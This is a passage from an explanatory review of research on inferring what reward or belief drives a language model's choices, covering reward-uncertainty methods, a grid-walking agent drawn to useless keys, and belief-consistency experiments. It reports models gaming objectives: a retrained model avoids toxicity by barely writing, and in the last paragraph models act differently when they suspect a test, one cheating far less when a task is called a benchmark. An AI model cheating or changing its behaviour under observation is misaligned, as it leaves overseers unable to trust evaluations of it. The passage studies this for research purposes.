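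The curves narrowed with each round, which Bou and colleagues present as evidence that their method was reducing the ambiguity. But with their formulas, a correct update can only narrow the curves, even if the new comparisons contradict the old ones. Narrower curves therefore reflect more confidence in the estimate, but they don't show that the true reward is among those still treated as plausible, or that a weighted sum of these features could represent it.

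The distribution is more useful as a warning about unfamiliar text. If weight $k$ has variance $\sigma_k^2$ and a response has features $\phi_k$, the uncertainty about its reward is

$$\operatorname{Var}[r] = \sum_k \sigma_k^2\, \phi_k^2$$

The features are measured relative to their averages in the training data, so unusual responses automatically get more uncertain rewards. This largely explains the correlation of 0.989 that Bou and colleagues found between uncertainty and distance from the training data. The uncertainty is still a useful warning. When they planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts, the reward was more uncertain for an affected response than for a clean one in 86–88% of pairs. A toxicity classifier did little better than chance at telling the two apart.

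Retraining gave a clearer result. When Bou and colleagues retrained a model with the average reward from the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by barely writing sentences, and one response was just "Edit. And". Models retrained with rewards from later rounds wrote fluent text, and their toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. Accuracy at predicting which response came from the trained model would have been a poor guide to this difference. In a separate comparison, a single-round fit was right 76.0% of the time and a five-round fit 75.2%. The forward check can therefore expose a bad reward, but passing it is only weak evidence that a reward is correct.

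Drawing several rewards from the distribution and training a model on each would be more informative than using only the average. If all the models behaved alike on new prompts, the remaining ambiguity about the reward would be harmless for those prompts. Any prompts on which the models differed would be useful to give the original model next.

### A useless key and a blurry map

Language models can also act as agents, taking a series of actions in an environment. As with the driver, their mistakes can then look like preferences. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to walk to a goal square in small grids. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time.

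In some ways the model behaved like an agent trying to reach the goal. It took optimal steps less often in larger grids and in those with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal steps were towards the key. In another set of grids, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected this key in 67% of runs. An observer who inferred the model's reward from these routes would probably conclude that it includes collecting keys, and a simulated agent with that reward would reproduce the detours.

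Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes interfered with following its instructions. Researchers could test whether the model's attraction to keys works like a preference by varying the length of the detour. An agent that valued the key would accept a detour up to some limit, and the same limit should predict its choices in other grids. If the word "key" instead triggers an association, the model's choices might not depend so consistently on distance.

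Researchers can also examine a language model's internal activity. Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network to decode the contents of each grid square from this activity. The resulting maps were blurry, but usually placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions. On average, 58% of the steps that were suboptimal in the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. This suggests that many steps that seemed not to serve the goal came from the model misperceiving the grid, much as a driver who overestimates traffic jams can seem to dislike the motorway.

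The evidence for this is suggestive at best. One or two of the four possible steps are usually optimal on any map, so some of the model's mistakes would look optimal on a wrong map by chance. Overall, the true grid explained the model's steps better than the decoded maps did. About 87% of steps were optimal on the true grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded maps. And when the researchers altered the model's internal activity, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. They found information about the grid but didn't establish that the model used it in the form they decoded.

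They doubt that IRL's usual assumptions hold for such agents. For example, Amin and Singh's experiments can identify an agent's reward if the agent always maximises it and keeps the same reward in every new environment. An agent that can be distracted by a useless key may not meet either condition.

### Predicting new choices from old ones

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran the kind of test that the forward check does not include. They inferred a belief from some of a model's choices and used it to predict other choices, including some in unfamiliar settings. But in most of the decisions, the prompt supplied the objective.

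The experiments used three settings: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each setting had 500 cases, and the model was asked 16 separate questions about each case. Some asked how likely an event was, and others asked for a decision. Several of the decisions were the same problem in different words. For example, the model might be told that it should act if the probability is above one third, that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that a bet gains two points if it wins and loses one if it fails. Someone who maximises expected value would use the same probability threshold in all three.

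Their model assumes that a single number $z$, the degree of belief that the event is true, explains all 16 answers to a case. For an instruction with threshold $t$, the probability of acting is given by

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{act}) = a + b\,\big[\operatorname{logit}(z) - \operatorname{logit}(t)\big]$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(z)$ is the logarithm of the odds $z/(1-z)$. If $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 3, a model that puts the chance of kidney disease at 20% will order the test 11% of the time when the threshold is one third, and 92% of the time when the threshold is 10%. This is a soft-optimal choice between two actions, with $b$ setting how consistently the model follows its belief.

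For the most capable models, beliefs inferred from one type of answer predicted the other type well, correctly ranking roughly 80–95% of pairs of cases. The predictions remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted $a$ and $b$ without one of the three wordings of the decision, one of the three settings, or both. Weaker models did much worse on these tests. They also tended to act only at a higher probability when the prompt described the decision as a bet.

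This supports an inferred quantity much more strongly than reproducing the data it came from would, because the fitting procedure did not guarantee that answers about kidney disease and werewolves would help predict answers about social science. But the prompts stated the payoffs, so the study shows that capable models can combine a fairly stable belief with an objective someone else gave them. We learn little about what they would choose without one. The decisions were also single choices, so we don't know whether the same approach would predict a long series of actions.

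One model may not be one agent. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Two runs of the same model can therefore reach different beliefs from the same evidence, and an observer who pools their choices might mistake the disagreement for noise.

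The largest gap may be between behaviour in tests and in ordinary use, because recent models often suspect that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which a related model cheated in 34% of runs normally, but in 7% when the prompt described the task as a benchmark. A reward fitted to test behaviour may therefore reproduce only test behaviour.
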